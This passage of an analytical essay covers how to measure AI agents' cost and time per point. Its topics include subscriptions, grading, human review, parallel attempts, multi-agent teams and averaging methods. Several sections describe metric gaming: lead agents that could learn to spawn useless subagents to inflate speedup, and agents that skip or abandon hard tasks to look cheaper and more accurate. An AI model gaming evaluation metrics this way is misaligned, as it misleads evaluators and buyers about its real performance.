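Many people use agents through a subscription with a usage limit, so one more session costs them nothing extra until they reach the limit. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, ran an experiment of 540 agent sessions on a personal subscription and valued the usage at $9.27 using list prices.

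A $100 monthly plan might allow usage that would cost $1,000 at list prices. A subscriber who uses all of it pays a tenth of the list price per point, while one who uses only $10 worth pays ten times the list price. If a company subsidises its own agent in this way, comparing prices paid favours that agent over rivals that charge by the token. Using list prices removes this advantage but overstates the cost to heavy subscribers. The subsidy can also change while the fee stays the same. When OpenAI cut Luna's price, subscription prices and limits did not change, but using Luna consumed fewer credits.

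An evaluator who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware may have no bill to report. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, didn't convert the computing time of its locally run models into dollars. Some of its tasks also involve a user simulated by another language model, which cost $52.01 in the runs with open-weight agents. The recorded cost of those runs therefore includes the simulated user but not the agents.

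Gundlach and colleagues instead use the price charged by the cheapest company that hosts each model. This makes open-weight models comparable with others, but running one privately may cost a different amount. A server that costs $10 an hour and can process 20 million tokens an hour costs $0.50 per million tokens if it is always busy, but $5 per million if it is busy a tenth of the time. A private user with little work may therefore pay more than the hosted price, and a large company with a steady supply of tasks may pay less.

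### Software, computers and licences

Li and colleagues left design-software licences and computing out of the cost of the circuit layouts. These costs could be substantial, because the private tasks used commercial programs and each had a time limit of one to 12 hours. Leaving them out favours agents that run many simulations or keep the software open for a long time.

Sol would keep its lower cost per point unless its extra computing and software costs exceeded Astra's by a fairly large amount, about $21 per task. Adding the same costs to both agents would narrow Sol's lead but not reverse it. If each needed an extra $50 of licences and computing per task, Astra would cost 1.4 times as much per point as Sol, down from nearly four times.

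The cost of computing can matter even when the software is free. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that have to find and operate specialised scientific models, such as one that estimates the distance of galaxies from images. Each agent had its own graphics processor and spent most of its time running code. A cost based on tokens would leave out that processor time, so an agent that wrote slow programs would look as cheap as one that wrote fast ones.

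### Grading, failures and repeats

Grading is a cost of the benchmark, and it belongs in the agent's cost only if the buyer would have to pay for the same checks. *UserSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents in conversations with changing users, reports agent and grading costs separately. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cost 4.3 yuan per task, and the judge and reviewer that assessed its work cost about 103 yuan. Claude Fable 5.1 cost 710.5 yuan per task, plus about 81 yuan for grading. Leaving out grading helps the cheapest agents most. Fable is 165 times as expensive as DeepSeek without grading, but only about seven times as expensive with it.

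When checks are part of how an agent works, their cost always counts. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) tests agents that revise their work after comments from a critic, and it includes the critic and the revisions in the total cost. With one critic and one round of comments, the agent reached 62.7% accuracy at $0.47 per attempt, or $0.75 per success.

Leaving out failed runs favours unreliable agents. Li and colleagues score failed attempts as zero and include them in the average. In the study of scientific agents, runs that didn't finish within the time limit have no score and are left out of the average. On an RNA-folding task, 61.7% of runs finished, compared with 95.3% on a set of astronomy questions. If unfinished runs cost as much as finished ones, the cost per finished run was 1.6 times the cost of a single run on the RNA task and 1.05 times on the astronomy questions.

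*SecondChance* counts the cost of unfinished attempts and treats unreported usage as missing, not as zero. Counting it as zero would make the agents with the most incomplete records look the cheapest.

Repeated runs count as cost only if the buyer needs them too. Wiedmann and colleagues found that a reliable comparison needs about five runs per configuration. Those repeats raise the evaluator's bill fivefold, but a buyer who runs the agent once pays for only one run. If the published score is the best of five runs, the cost has to include all five and the cost of selecting the best one.

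### The cost of designing the agent

Developers often try many combinations of prompts, models and settings before they publish the best one. If this search costs F dollars and the agent then does N tasks, the search adds F/N dollars to the cost of each task. Leaving this cost out favours heavily tuned agents over ones that work well without tuning.

Wiedmann and colleagues carried out 18,240 runs to study how settings affect results. A developer who searched as thoroughly to tune a product would have to recover the cost of every losing configuration. Such a search would add the cost of about 18 runs to each task if spread over 1,000 tasks, and about 2% of the cost of one run if spread over a million.

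Such costs can outweigh a small difference in price per task. In Mehta's comparison, described earlier, the agent with the extra training was the cheapest at $0.27 per task, and the next cheapest was $0.31. If the $0.27 excludes the training, and the training cost $1,000, it would take 25,000 tasks for the $0.04 saving to cover it.

### Human review and rework

*ACEM* (2026), a method of estimating the cost of software projects that use agents, calculates the human cost of a task roughly as

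wage × (hours of review + chance of rejection × hours of rework)

The cost of having a person fix an agent's work can be much larger than the cost of running the model. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined code changes by an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the automated tests on 38% of the issues, but none of the 15 changes that METR reviewed by hand was ready to use. Fixing one would have taken a person 42 minutes on average, which costs $70 at $100 an hour.

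Tasks that take agents similar amounts of time can require very different amounts of human rework. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a typical agent took 9 minutes to prepare an accounts payable workpaper and 12 minutes for accounts receivable, but 68% of the accounts payable workpapers passed every check, compared with 4% for accounts receivable. If an accountant had to redo every failure from scratch, the human work would average 1.3 to 1.9 hours per workpaper for accounts payable and 6 to 10 hours for accounts receivable. These are upper estimates, because many failures may need only small corrections.

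*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete calculation of this kind. It covers 220 tasks from OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, also called GDPval. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task, which cost $361 at typical wages. Reviewing a model's version took an expert 109 minutes and cost $86. The paper counts a model's work as acceptable if experts rated it better than the human version, which happened with probability w.

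Write M for the model's cost, R for the cost of review and H for the cost of having the expert do the task. If the expert tries the model once and does the task by hand when the result isn't good enough, the expected cost is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

If the expert keeps trying the model until the result is acceptable, it is

(M + R) / w

which is the cost per success with review included in the price of every attempt. The table converts the published savings ratios into dollars.

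| Model | Win rate | Model cost per attempt | Model cost per win | One attempt, then the expert | Retry until acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | $0.56 | $401 | $681 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | $0.98 | $341 | $296 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | $2.14 | $319 | $246 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | $1.95 | $306 | $221 |

GPT-4o is the cheapest model per win if only the model's bill is counted, but the most expensive once review and rework are included. Using it then costs more than having the expert do the task without AI. GPT-5 moves from third cheapest to cheapest. Its bill is less than 1% of the cost of an attempt with review, so its price matters much less than its win rate.

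OpenAI has since argued that an expensive model can be better value even for routine requests, because it needs fewer retries and less review. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells expensive models, but GDPval's figures support it for work that people have to check carefully.

The calculation probably overstates the amount of rework. Experts most often judged GPT-5's losing work to be acceptable but weaker than the human version, so a client might have used it. But they rated about 3% of the failures as catastrophic, and the formulas leave out the damage these would cause. Patwardhan and colleagues also had no cost data for the Claude, Gemini and Grok models they tested, although Claude Opus 4.1 had the best results.

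Lijo reworked the figures in October 2026 without assuming that a rejected draft has to be redone from scratch. If fixing a draft can take anything from no work to a full redo, GPT-5 makes the expert between 1.12 and 3.56 times as fast. By the same reasoning, the work is between 1.2 and 4.2 times cheaper. The upper limits assume that no draft needs fixing, so they depend almost entirely on how long the expert spends on review.

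The four models in the table are now old, and a much better one would come closer to those limits. If a model had a 90% win rate and GPT-5's price, a task would cost about $123, of which $86 is for review. Another model with the same win rate and a tenth of the price would have a tenth of the cost per point if only tokens were counted, but it would reduce the buyer's total cost by less than 1%.

Having another model do the review is cheaper, but it can still be a waste. In Lijo's experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted 20 short financial briefs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked every figure and found nothing to correct. Using both models cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, which also produced no errors.

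### What a cost figure has to come with

Before using a cost figure, a reader needs to know at least:

- which prices the evaluator used, from which provider and on what date, and how the figure treats subscriptions and private hardware
- how many tokens of new input, cache storage, cached input and output the agent used, so that the reader can apply current prices
- whether the figure includes failed, unfinished and repeated runs, and how it treats missing usage records
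- whether it includes software, computers, licences, grading, the design of the agent, and human review and rework

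## Wall-clock time and parallel agents

Time per point depends on whether the evaluator counts wall-clock time or total agent time. A person waiting for a result cares about wall-clock time, while whoever pays for the computing cares more about total agent time. Running several agents at once usually reduces wall-clock time but increases total agent time, so it can improve wall-clock time per point and worsen cost per point.

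### Three measures of time

Suppose a lead agent plans a market report in 5 minutes, three other agents research it for 10, 10 and 30 minutes, and the lead agent then writes it up in 10 minutes. Total agent time is 65 minutes. The three agents can do their research at the same time, but the planning has to come before it and the writing after. The longest chain of steps that must follow one another, called the critical path, takes 5 + 30 + 10 = 45 minutes, and adding more agents can't make the report ready any sooner.

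Wall-clock time is 65 minutes if one agent does everything and 45 minutes if the three researchers work in parallel. Two researchers would be as fast as three, because one could do both short pieces. To finish sooner, the lead agent would have to split the long piece. Three parts of 10 minutes each would cut the critical path to 25 minutes and leave total agent time at 65.

Evaluators also run many benchmark tasks at once, which shortens the evaluation without making the agent faster. Take an agent that needs 10 minutes for each of 100 tasks and scores 50. Running the tasks one at a time takes 1,000 minutes, or 20 minutes per point. Running 20 at a time takes 50 minutes, or one minute per point, yet a user with a single task waits 10 minutes in both cases. Wall-clock hours for a whole benchmark, like those in *Agents' Last Exam*, can therefore be compared only between configurations that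 ran the same number of tasks at once. Timing each task separately and averaging the results removes this effect.

### Four attempts at once

Suppose one attempt at a task succeeds 40% of the time, costs $1 and takes 10 minutes. A buyer who retries until success needs 2.5 attempts on average, so a success costs $2.50 and takes 25 minutes.

Now the buyer starts four attempts at once and has a perfect selector, which finds a correct result whenever there is one. All four attempts fail with probability 0.6⁴, or 13%, so the batch succeeds 87% of the time. Each batch costs $4 and takes 10 minutes, or $4.60 and 11.5 minutes per success. Time per success falls by more than half, but cost per success rises by 84%.

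The extra money pays for attempts that a buyer running them one at a time would not have started. Up to four attempts in sequence have the same 87% chance of success, but the buyer stops at the first success and so makes only 2.2 attempts on average. The cost and time per success stay at $2.50 and 25 minutes.

In general, if k attempts run at once, each with cost c, duration t and success probability p, then:

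- cost per success = k × c / (1 − (1 − p)^k)
- wall-clock time per success = t / (1 − (1 − p)^k)

| Attempts at once | Chance that one succeeds | Cost per success | Wall-clock time per success | Total agent time per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $2.50 | 25.0 min | 25 min |
| 2 | 64% | $3.13 | 15.6 min | 31 min |
| 4 | 87% | $4.60 | 11.5 min | 46 min |
| 8 | 98% | $8.14 | 10.2 min | 81 min |

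Wall-clock time per success can't fall below the 10 minutes that one attempt takes, while cost rises almost in proportion to the number of attempts. Moving from four attempts to eight saves 1.3 minutes per success and costs another $3.54. Ranking these options by time per success alone would always favor adding more attempts, even though running one at a time has the lowest cost per success.

The gain in speed depends heavily on the selector. If the buyer picks one of the four results at random, the chance of success is still 40%, so a success costs $10 and takes 25 minutes. If a person instead spends five minutes checking each result and stops at the first correct one, a success takes 37.5 minutes with sequential retries and 24 minutes with four parallel attempts. Parallelism then saves 36% of the time, compared with 54% when checking takes no time.

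Attempts also vary in length. If each is equally likely to take 5 or 15 minutes, the average is still 10 minutes, but the slowest of four takes 14.4 minutes on average. A selector that waits for all four would need 16.5 minutes per success. One that checks results as they arrive and cancels the remaining attempts after a success would save some time and money.

As with retries, parallel attempts help little if they tend to fail on the same tasks. In *cua-speedrun*, GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort attempted 50 computer tasks five times each. A single attempt fully completed 87.2% of the tasks on average, and at least one of the five attempts completed 88.0%. At $0.53 per attempt, running all five at once would raise the cost per completed task from $0.61 to $3.02 and reduce the time per completed task by less than 1%.

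### Teams that share a task

Agents can also divide a task between them or discuss it as they work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models and six benchmarks in 260 configurations. Most teams had three working agents. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs. In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task in rounds. A centralised team has a lead agent that assigns and checks the work, and a hybrid team also lets the other agents message each other directly.

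| Structure | Success rate | Turns | Success per relative turn | Published "success/1K tokens" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.466 | 7.2 | 0.466 | 67.7 |
| Independent | 0.370 | 11.4 | 0.234 | 42.4 |
| Decentralised | 0.477 | 26.1 | 0.132 | 23.9 |
| Centralised | 0.463 | 27.7 | 0.120 | 21.5 |
| Hybrid | 0.452 | 44.3 | 0.074 | 13.6 |

A turn is one round of reasoning and response. The fourth column shows each system's success rate divided by the ratio of its turns to a single agent's. Decentralised teams succeeded slightly more often than single agents but took 3.6 times as many turns, so they scored 0.132 on this measure, compared with 0.466 for single agents.

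This ratio measures total work, because it adds up the turns of the whole team. The time a user waits could be quite different. If the three agents in a decentralised team shared the 26.1 turns equally and worked at the same time, each would take 8.7 turns. The user would then wait 18 turns per success, compared with 15 for a single agent. By the same reasoning, an independent team would need only about 10, so it might deliver each success in a third less time than a single agent, despite its lower success rate. These rough estimates assume that all turns take equally long and that no agent waits for another.

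The units in the last column can't be right. A rate of 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens would mean one success for every 15 tokens. Kim and colleagues give an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, which at a success rate of 46.6% would be about 0.1 successes per 1,000 tokens. Two other possible units don't match that average either. A single agent would have used about 6,900 tokens per trial if the column shows successes per million tokens, or about 690 if it shows percentage points per 1,000 tokens.

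The column also conflicts with the statement that all the systems had the same total budget of reasoning tokens. If they had used the same number of tokens, success per token would vary only as much as the success rate, which is 29% higher for the best structure than for the worst. Instead, success per token is five times as high for the single agent as for the hybrid team. Whatever the unit, the figures imply that decentralised teams used about 2.9 times as many tokens as single agents, and hybrid teams 4.8 times as many.

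The paper's overheads, from 58% for independent teams to 515% for hybrid teams, match the extra turns in the table. One passage describes the same overheads as token budgets 1.6 to 6.2 times as large as a single agent's, which suggests that the extra turns weren't short enough to keep token use equal. A single agent was also limited to 10 iterations, while a decentralised team could take 27, from three agents with three iterations in each of three rounds. The paper may have matched only part of the token use, such as reasoning but not messages. The safer reading is that the teams used more tokens, which makes their nearly unchanged average success rate look worse.

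That average also combines very different results. The last column below gives the relative change from the single agent's success rate for the worst and best team structures.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst and best change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralised | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralised | −35% to +9% |
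| Workbench (office work) | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralised | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | −70% to −39% |

Financial questions suit a team because one agent can read company filings while others look at news and operations. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite to the grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

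Even on Finance Agent, the centralised team's gain is too small to offset its extra turns, assuming it took the average number. Its success per relative turn would be about 0.16, less than half the single agent's 0.35. The team might still be worth using if missing an answer would have serious consequences or someone needs the result quickly.

The small differences are uncertain, particularly on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where each configuration attempted only 20 tasks. The most reliable pattern was that teams helped less when the single agent was already good, and helped little or not at all once it succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. The benefit also varied between models of similar general ability. On BrowseComp-Plus, the best team structure improved on a single agent by 7% with GPT-5.2 and by 39% with Gemini 3.0 Pro. Much stronger models have since come out, so the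 results are a better guide to which tasks suit a team than to what today's teams can do.

Larger teams may also lose their speed advantage. Total turns grew faster than the number of agents, and Kim and colleagues extrapolate to about 157 turns for a team of ten. That would be nearly 16 turns per agent, more than twice as many as a single agent needs for the whole task.

Separate teams of agents can also work on the same problem and share their findings. In *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025), automated laboratories, each made up of several agents, searched for better ways to prompt a model on mathematics problems and read each other's papers. Three laboratories working in parallel cost $279.6, compared with $92.0 for one. The three laboratories progressed faster and improved accuracy by 13.7% over the starting level, compared with 11.4% for the single laboratory. Each percent of improvement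 cost about $20 with three laboratories and $8 with one, and each additional percent from the two extra laboratories cost about $82.

### Critical steps and inflated speedups

Measuring the critical path in minutes is difficult because servers and tools vary in speed, so some developers count steps instead. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model, introduced Agent Swarm, in which a lead agent splits a task between subagents that work at the same time. Kimi measures such a run in critical steps:

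critical steps = sum over all stages of (steps by the lead agent + steps by the slowest subagent)

If the lead agent takes 2 steps and three parallel subagents take 5, 8 and 20, that stage has 22 critical steps, although the agents took 35 steps in total. Another subagent reduces the critical steps only if it takes over some of the 20-step job.

In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide total steps by critical steps to get an idealised speedup, here 35/22, or about 1.6. They warn that redundant subagents can inflate it. If the lead agent creates a fourth subagent that repeats the 20-step job, total steps rise to 55 while critical steps stay at 22, so the measured speedup rises to 2.5. The run costs more and finishes no sooner. The ratio compares a run with a sequential version of itself, so unnecessary work counts as time saved.

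Wu and colleagues compared ways of training a lead agent and its subagents to answer difficult research questions from BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark. The last column shows critical steps per question divided by accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy | Critical steps per question | Speedup | Critical steps per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.50% | 403 | 1.35 | 556 |
| Lead agent only | 70.39% | 422 | 1.42 | 599 |
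| Both, same reward for all | 71.00% | 323 | 1.39 | 455 |
| Both, reward adjusted for each subagent's report | 73.49% | 244 | 1.71 | 332 |

Training only the lead agent increased the speedup but also lengthened the critical path and lowered accuracy. Models with similar speedups can also differ in critical path length and accuracy. Ling-3-Flash without this training had a speedup of 1.69 and Qwen3.8-Max had 1.67, but Ling took 251 critical steps per question and answered 58.0% correctly, while Qwen took 159 and answered 72.3% correctly. Ling was slightly more accurate without subagents, at 59.0%.

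An agent rewarded for speedup during training could learn to create useless subagents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes how Kimi's developers dealt with this. Early in training, the lead agent earns extra reward for running work in parallel and for having all its subagents finish. The developers gradually reduce both rewards to zero, so by the end of training the agent is rewarded only for the result of the task.

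Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, measured speedup in time instead of steps. Their benchmark has 400 examples of eight kinds of task, such as downloading sets of files and finding the causes of system failures. They define parallelism gain as

(time spent on all model calls + time spent on all tool calls) / wall-clock time

A gain of 1 means nothing overlapped. Running more subagents at once didn't reliably increase the gain. Kimi K2.5 had the most subagents running on average but no higher gain than Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with a moderate number. A high gain didn't guarantee a high score either. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 38.6 on the eight tasks, compared with 50.5 for GPT-5.4.

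Redundant calls inflate this measure in the same way as redundant steps, and a busy server can inflate it too. Suppose a call takes 10 seconds on its own but 20 seconds when four run at once. The four calls add up to 80 seconds and finish in 20, so the measured gain is 4. Running them one after another would have taken 40 seconds, so the real speedup is 2.

Dividing a task among agents can lower cost per point as well as save time. Gao and colleagues gave a single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent the same average budget as a swarm led by that model and let it revise its work until the budget ran out. On long-text generation, the single agent scored 31.25 and the swarm 40.50, so the swarm cost about 23% less per point. The swarm also did better on two of the other three tasks. Its subagents could use other models, which may explain part of the advantage, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of parallel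 work.

The division has to respect the dependencies between steps. *ParaAgent* (2026) found that small agents that made tool calls in parallel while ignoring these dependencies did no better than agents that made them one at a time. Its own agent first maps the dependencies, then runs only independent calls in parallel. Its task completion rate was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of the best other agent of its size, which searched through alternatives and backtracked when one failed.

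### A standard clock for computer-use agents

Published times are hard to compare if teams use different machines and start the clock at different moments. *cua-speedrun* runs all its agents on identical virtual machines. The clock starts when the agent receives the instruction and stops when the agent finishes or reaches a limit. The measured time excludes setting up the machine, waiting for a free slot and grading the result. The benchmark's software also separates the time the agent takes from the time the computer takes to carry out actions and return screenshots.

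The main test used 50 OSWorld tasks and 56 agent configurations. The scores include partial credit. The last two columns below show average time and cost per task, each divided by the score.

| Configuration and reasoning effort | Score | Time per task | Cost per task | Seconds per point | Cents per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 61.8 | 73.6 s | $0.011 | 1.19 | 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6 | 85.9 s | $0.390 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
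| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8 | 89.5 s | $0.531 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 91.6 | 126.8 s | $0.708 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6 | 127.1 s | $0.108 | 1.39 | 0.12 |
| Kimi K3, maximum | 89.6 | 443.7 s | $0.503 | 4.95 | 0.56 |

Luna takes the least time per task, but its score is so much lower that Opus and Astra at low effort take less time per point. The difference between those two is too small to matter, since Astra's average time had a standard deviation of 2.2 seconds over five repeats. Gemini matches the score and speed of Astra at extra high effort for about 15% of the cost. Kimi scores close to the leaders and costs about as much per point as Astra at low effort, but takes five times as long.

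On the longer tasks of OSWorld2, one model has the lower cost per point and another the lower time per point. GPT-6 Astra at high effort scored 75.0 in 914 seconds per task and cost $7.39. Muse Spark 1.3 at minimal effort scored 34.0 in 1,516 seconds and cost $0.39. Per point, Muse Spark costs less than an eighth as much but takes 3.7 times as long.

### Fast models and fast servers

Opus was slightly faster per task than Astra on OSWorld even though it produced more tokens per task (1,795 compared with 1,579). To remove the effect of providers' server speeds, *cua-speedrun* estimated how long each agent would take if every model produced 100 tokens per second. At that rate, Astra is faster.

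Measured times are the better guide for someone choosing an agent today, because they reflect the speed of the servers the agent will use. The estimate is more useful for judging the model's own efficiency, or for predicting how the comparison might change if a provider sped up its service. The estimate leaves out the time a model takes to read its input, so it could still favour a model that reads a lot and writes little.

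Producing fewer tokens doesn't always make an agent faster. Gemini 3 Flash Preview used more tokens at medium reasoning effort than at low effort on OSWorld, yet it finished much sooner:

| Reasoning effort | Score | Tokens per task | Model calls per task | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33.6 | 1,598 | 56.0 | 492 s | $1.40 |
| Medium | 57.6 | 4,125 | 32.5 | 268 s | $0.59 |
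| High | 59.6 | 5,167 | 37.9 | 337 s | $0.81 |

At low effort, the model kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text with key combinations. Thinking longer before each action helped it avoid such mistakes. Moving from low to medium effort cut time per point by about two thirds and cost per point by three quarters.

The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6 on OSWorld at both settings, but medium effort took about twice as long and cost about twice as much. On the harder OSWorld2 tasks, medium effort raised its score from 35.3 to 59.9 and its average time from 1,387 to 2,052 seconds, so time per point fell slightly. High effort took another 1,007 seconds and added only 0.3 points.

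Agents can also save time by planning several actions in each response. Restricting Astra at extra high effort to one action per response left its OSWorld score unchanged but raised its average time from 127 to 183 seconds. The computer carries out the actions one after another in both cases, so the time saved comes from waiting for fewer model calls and screenshots.

A faster connection for actions and screenshots reduced the computer's processing time from 12.7 to 0.3 seconds per task, but Astra's total time at low effort rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. Screenshots arrived before programs had finished responding. After opening a Save As window, for example, the agent received a screenshot without the window and requested another 5.8 seconds later. The average number of steps rose from 5.9 to 8.2, and cost per task rose from $0.53 to $0.91.

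### Server load, rate limits and timeouts

Measured times also depend on how busy the provider's servers are. *cua-speedrun* notes that its times reflect conditions when the tests ran and that providers can change their speed afterwards. A model tested at a busy hour may look slower than one tested at night, even on identical virtual machines. Alternating between configurations and repeating the runs at different times of day would make the comparison fairer.

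Rate limits affect parallel agents most. Suppose a provider lets a customer process 400,000 tokens per minute and each agent uses 100,000. Four agents can work at full speed. Eight agents would share the same allowance, so each would take twice as long on average, and the customer would get no more work done per minute than with four. Cost per point stays the same if waiting is free, but time per point for each task doubles. A customer with a low limit may therefore get much less from a team of agents than the evaluator did.

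An evaluator has to decide whether to count such waiting. Including it measures the delay that a user with the same limit would experience, while excluding it better measures the agent itself. The evaluator also has to decide whether to count retries. *cua-speedrun* reruns a task if its own infrastructure fails, but if the agent fails, the attempt ends and counts toward the score.

A time limit can change time per point in either direction. Imagine an agent that solves half of 100 tasks in 10 minutes each and needs 90 minutes for each of the others:

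| Time limit per task | Score | Average time per task | Time per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 50 min | 0.50 min |
| 60 minutes | 50 | 35 min | 0.70 min |
| 15 minutes | 50 | 12.5 min | 0.25 min |

The 15-minute limit gives the best time per point, although the agent fails every hard task. With a 60-minute limit, the agent spends an hour on each hard task and still scores no points. Published times per point are therefore hard to compare if the evaluators used different limits, even for the same agent and tasks.

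Heavy server load can also lower the score when tasks have a time limit. If a slow server stretches the 10-minute tasks to 16 minutes, the agent exceeds the 15-minute limit on all of them and scores zero. A fixed limit on steps or tokens would keep server speed from affecting the score, but it wouldn't stop a slow agent from taking hours. Evaluators who use a time limit can report how many attempts reached it, so readers can tell whether a slow server might explain a low score.

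## Averaging over tasks and the uncertainty of the ratio

A benchmark run gives a cost and a score for every task. An evaluator can calculate cost per point by dividing the total cost by the total score or by averaging the cost per point of each task, and the two methods can rank agents in opposite orders.

### Totals and averages

Agent X costs $1 per attempt and succeeds with probability 0.5 on one task and 0.1 on another. Agent Y costs $2 per attempt and succeeds with probability 0.4 on both.

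| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt at each task | $2 | $4 |
| Expected successes | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Total cost divided by expected successes | $3.33 | $5.00 |
| Cost per success on the first task | $2 | $5 |
| Cost per success on the second task | $10 | $5 |
| Average of the two | $6.00 | $5.00 |

The totals suit a buyer who has many such tasks, tries each one once and keeps whatever succeeds. This buyer should choose X. The average suits a buyer who needs every task solved and retries until it is. Solving both tasks costs this buyer $12 with X and $10 with Y.

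The statistician Udny Yule met the same choice when comparing death rates across age groups. According to *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015), Yule called the two methods a "ratio of averages" and an "average of ratios". The totals are also an average of the per-task ratios, but one that weights each task by the points it earned:

ΣC / ΣS = Σ(S × C/S) / ΣS

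X's second task earns a sixth of its expected points, so its $10 gets a sixth of the weight.

A single task that the agent never solves makes the average of the per-task ratios infinite, unless the calculation includes a fallback such as Erol and colleagues' human expert. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses totals and explicitly rejects averaging per-task efficiencies.

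The average also requires repeated runs. After a single attempt, a task's cost per success is either the price of that attempt or infinite. Even after ten attempts at X's second task, the cost per success would be $10 with one success and $5 with two. In simulations, Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, found that the average of individual ratios can be biased and vary much more than the ratio of the two means.

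Computer architects have argued for decades about how to average benchmark results. In *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, Nematallah (2026) argues that the choice of mean should depend on what the user wants to maximise or minimise, and recommends the geometric mean when an equal percentage change matters equally on every task. The geometric mean of X's two costs is $4.47, which puts X ahead of Y again. But no buyer in this example would pay $4.47 per success, so the geometric mean is a poor guide to spending.

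Totals can also reverse a result that holds in every group of tasks, a form of Simpson's paradox. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) traces the paradox to groups that carry different weights in the two totals. On a benchmark, both agents face the same tasks, but the weights differ if one agent solves more of the hard ones:

| | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| 50 easy tasks | 40 successes for $40 ($1.00 each) | 40 successes for $48 ($1.20 each) |
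| 50 hard tasks | 20 successes for $180 ($9.00 each) | 1 success for $10 ($10.00) |
| All tasks | 60 successes for $220 ($3.67 each) | 41 successes for $58 ($1.41 each) |

P costs less per success than Q on both easy and hard tasks, but its overall cost per success is 2.6 times Q's because a third of its successes are on hard tasks.

### Skipping the expensive tasks

Q benefits from having almost no hard successes, and an agent can get the same benefit by not attempting hard tasks at all. Take a run with total cost C and total score S, and a task in it that cost c and earned s points. If that task cost more per point than the run as a whole, then c > s × C/S. Without it, cost per point is

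(C − c) / (S − s) < (C − s × C/S) / (S − s) = C/S

Dropping a task whose cost per point is above the overall cost per point always lowers the overall figure, as long as the other tasks earn some points. Dropping a task that cost money and earned no points has the same effect. After each drop, more of the remaining tasks may lie above the new, lower figure. An agent that kept dropping such tasks would end up with only the task on which it has the lowest cost per point.

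Suppose a benchmark has 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones, each worth one point:

| Tasks attempted | Points | Cost | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 70 | $43 | $0.61 |
| 60 easy | 54 | $3 | $0.06 |
| 40 hard | 16 | $40 | $2.50 |

Skipping the hard tasks cuts cost per point by a factor of 11 but loses 16 points. It is the right choice for a buyer who values a point at less than $2.50, but it would leave a buyer who values a point at $5 worse off by $40.

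The result looks even better if the evaluator excludes skipped tasks from accuracy, which then rises from 70% to 90%. An agent that skips difficult tasks would appear both cheaper and more accurate than one that attempts them. Counting skipped tasks as failures corrects the accuracy, but cost per point stays at $0.06.

Time and spending limits, such as the 15-minute limit described earlier, have a similar effect, and so does choosing a subset of cheap tasks. With 45 of the easy tasks and five of the hard ones, the same agent would cost $0.17 per point. A random half of the benchmark would have about 30 easy and 20 hard tasks, and would give roughly the original $0.61. For the same reason, costs per point on the 50 OSWorld tasks in *cua-speedrun* can't represent costs per point on all of OSWorld unless the subset has the same mix of tasks.

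### Stopping runs early

Some developers try to save money by stopping runs that look likely to fail. Stopping early is a real improvement if it ends bad attempts at tasks the agent can solve. If it mainly ends attempts at hard tasks, it is another way of skipping them.

*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 147,002 runs by coding agents, covering four combinations of model and harness. Attempts at the same task usually ended the same way, with an intraclass correlation between 0.71 and 0.82, where 1 means that every attempt at a task has the same outcome. After the first 20,000 tokens, the paper's predictors could partly separate hard tasks from easy ones, but they did no better than chance at telling a successful attempt from a failed attempt at the same task.

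A monitor like this stops hard tasks, but only after the agent has used 20,000 tokens. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that screening tasks before they start would do the same without using those tokens. They also used recorded attempts to compare restarting a run with letting it continue, under a shared token limit. Continuing solved more tasks at a lower average token cost in 216 of 224 settings.

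Early stopping can also save money on easy tasks by ending runs that have already done enough. *EET* (2026), a method for stopping coding agents early, stopped agents more often and saved more money on 194 simple software issues than on 306 complex ones. The agents also solved more of the simple issues, so giving up on difficult work didn't account for most of the saving.

### Agents that pursue the ratio

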